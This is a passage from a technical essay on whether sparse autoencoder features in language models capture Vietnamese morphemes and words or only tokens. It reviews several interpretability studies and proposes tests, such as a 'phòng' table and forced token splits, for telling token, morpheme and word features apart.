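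The order is plausible and would fit the early joining of tokens in English. But all of these features are active in nearly all Vietnamese sentences, so none can represent a particular morpheme or compound. The descriptions also use "morpheme" loosely. GPT-4.1 described one Vietnamese feature in layer 5 as marking morphemes, suffixes or letter clusters in Romanian and other Eastern European names, because its highest scores came from sentences about Romanian rivers.

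Andrylie and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving them to another language model, which had to predict whether a feature was active in new texts. With the descriptions of Vietnamese features, its average accuracy was 76% for whole sentences and 77% for highlighted words, compared with 50% for guessing. With the description about Romanian names, its accuracy for sentences was only 52%.

A good score on this test is weak evidence about which units the features respond to. Since the features are active in almost every Vietnamese sentence, most of the sentences without activity must be in other languages. A description could therefore score well just by mentioning Vietnamese, even if it were wrong about compounds. A much better test would compare the positions where each feature is active with the word boundaries in a segmented corpus.

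### Why SAEs favour tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an English model from 2019. They ran each vocabulary token through the model by itself, after the start-of-text marker, and recorded which features activated. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Among the first 21 features of the layer 8 SAE, they labelled several with a single token, such as "told", "example" and "Pier".

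Token frequency is part of the reason. Training reduces the average error over a large corpus, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others. A feature that reproduces a very common token reduces this average more than a feature for a rare idea does. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the SAEs reconstructed frequent tokens more accurately and with fewer active features. Larger SAEs had more features that responded to only a few specific tokens.

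The other reason is that an SAE can reconstruct hidden states with fairly low error just by recognising recent tokens. In GPT-2 small, a hidden state computed from only the last three tokens of a text was generally close to the one computed from the whole text, even in deep layers. Much of a token's starting vector can remain in those layers.

In Vietnamese, a feature for "học" would therefore be weak evidence of a morpheme. With enough Vietnamese in its training text, an SAE with 131,072 features could give nearly every syllable its own feature, even if the model's later computations treated "học" only as a vocabulary entry.

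Dooms and Wilhelm reduced the problem by adding a table T to the SAE, with one learned vector for each token t:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + T(t)

The table supplies what is typical of the token, and the features account for the effect of context. In GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed hidden states as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features activated on any single token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each SAE blind and judged the new features more complex, though they call this evidence preliminary. The table also improved reconstruction in the larger Pythia 1.4B.

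The method would probably be more useful for finding Vietnamese words than morphemes. If "học" is both a token and a morpheme, the table would absorb whatever is common to all its uses, including the meaning "study". A feature for the morpheme might then disappear along with the feature for the token. By contrast, T("sinh") is the same in "học sinh" (student) and "vệ sinh" (hygiene), so the remaining features, not the table, would have to distinguish the two words.

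### Features for longer stretches of text

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that training SAEs on single tokens rewards details of wording and formatting at the expense of meaning. They averaged the hidden states of 32 to 512 neighbouring tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average it receives, and another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document. They compared these with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal. Temporal also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. They trained all the SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same one billion tokens of text.

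| Test | Best token-level SAE | Chunk-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage from the same document with few shared words | 64.1% (Temporal) | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Detecting backtracking without its usual cue words | under 5% (both) | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |

In a random sample of 1,000 features from each SAE, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. A feature counted if it had a stable meaning in at least six of ten texts on which it was strongly active and could not be explained by a surface rule alone, such as a fixed phrase.

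Backtracking here means giving up one plan and trying another. Wang and colleagues removed words such as "wait" from passages that describe backtracking, and separately kept the words but removed the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature usually activated on the change of plan without the words, and not on the words alone. Temporal was the best detector on the original passages.

The results support the claim that token-level SAEs depend heavily on wording. But some of the difference follows from the design, since averaging over at least 32 tokens makes it hard for any single token to dominate. Averaging also mixes the passage's morphemes and words. In Vietnamese, 32 tokens are often a whole sentence, so SAEs that use these averages could find the sentence's topic but not show whether "học" and "sinh" form a unit. The two controls are the useful part for Vietnamese because they separate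 a meaning from its usual spelling.

### How to tell a morpheme feature from a token feature

A morpheme feature for "học" should be active in both "học sinh" and "khoa học" (science), where the syllable means study or learning, and inactive where the same letters have nothing to do with study. "Phòng" is a clearer test because its meaning varies more. It means "room" in "văn phòng" (office) and "phòng khách" (living room), but "guard" in "quốc phòng" (national defence), and it has no meaning of its own in "xà phòng" (soap). The table shows where three possible features should be active at the token "phòng".

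| Feature for | văn phòng | phòng khách | quốc phòng | xà phòng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "phòng" | active | active | active | active |
| The morpheme "phòng" (room) | active | active | silent | silent |
| The word "văn phòng" (office) | active | silent | silent | silent |

A generative model processes "phòng" in "phòng khách" before "khách", so the earlier part of the sentence should make the meaning clear. Otherwise, a feature might be inactive at "phòng" only because the meaning is still ambiguous.

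The morpheme feature should also stay active when the tokens change. Researchers can force the tokeniser to split "phòng" into "ph" and "òng". The token feature should then be inactive, while the morpheme feature should become active at "òng", once the model has the whole syllable. A feature for the fragment "òng" would also be active there, but it would be active in "dòng" (line) and "vòng" (circle) too when they are split the same way. Capital letters and missing spaces also change the token, so they can serve as a milder test.

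A feature for the word "học sinh" (pupil) should be inactive at "học", active at "sinh", and inactive throughout "sinh học" (biology). A feature for the token pair "học" + "sinh" would also pass these tests, and such features were very common in GPT-2. To distinguish the two, researchers need sentences in which the tokens are adjacent but belong to different words. In "Khoa học sinh ra từ sự tò mò" (science is born of curiosity), "học" ends "khoa học" (science) and "sinh" begins "sinh ra" (be born). Only a feature for the pair would be active at "sinh" here.

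Even a feature that passed this test might not show that the model joins the syllables. In the toy example, the vector (3, 4) is just the sum of 3 × (1, 0) for "học" and 4 × (0, 1) for "sinh". The SAE still represents it with a single feature for "học sinh", because it can use only one feature at a time. The features for the separate syllables are inactive, although both parts are still in the vector. Researchers would therefore need to use a probe to check whether the hidden state still contains the syllables, as they did with token erasure in English.

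They would also need to change the feature and see whether the model's answers change. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) shows why both steps matter. It studies how models, mainly Gemma 3 4B, choose the language of a translation. In the middle layers, shifting the hidden state at the end of the prompt along a single direction could switch the output to English, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect. In later layers, SAE features clearly distinguished related target languages, but interventions at the same position did not change the model's choice. An SAE can therefore miss something the model uses, partly because its reconstruction is never perfect, and the features it does find can have no effect where researchers test them.

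Neither Andrylie and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues set out to run tests like these, and the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B would be a poor choice for them. EleutherAI trained those SAEs on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Andrylie and colleagues note that an SAE is more likely to form a separate feature for something frequent in its training text. The five training languages had fewer features that met the frequency thresholds than the other languages did. German, for example, had 13 and Vietnamese had 37. The SAEs may have divided German into many narrow features, each too rare to qualify, but had only broad ones for Vietnamese. A search for "học" or "học sinh" would therefore need an SAE trained on a large amount of Vietnamese.
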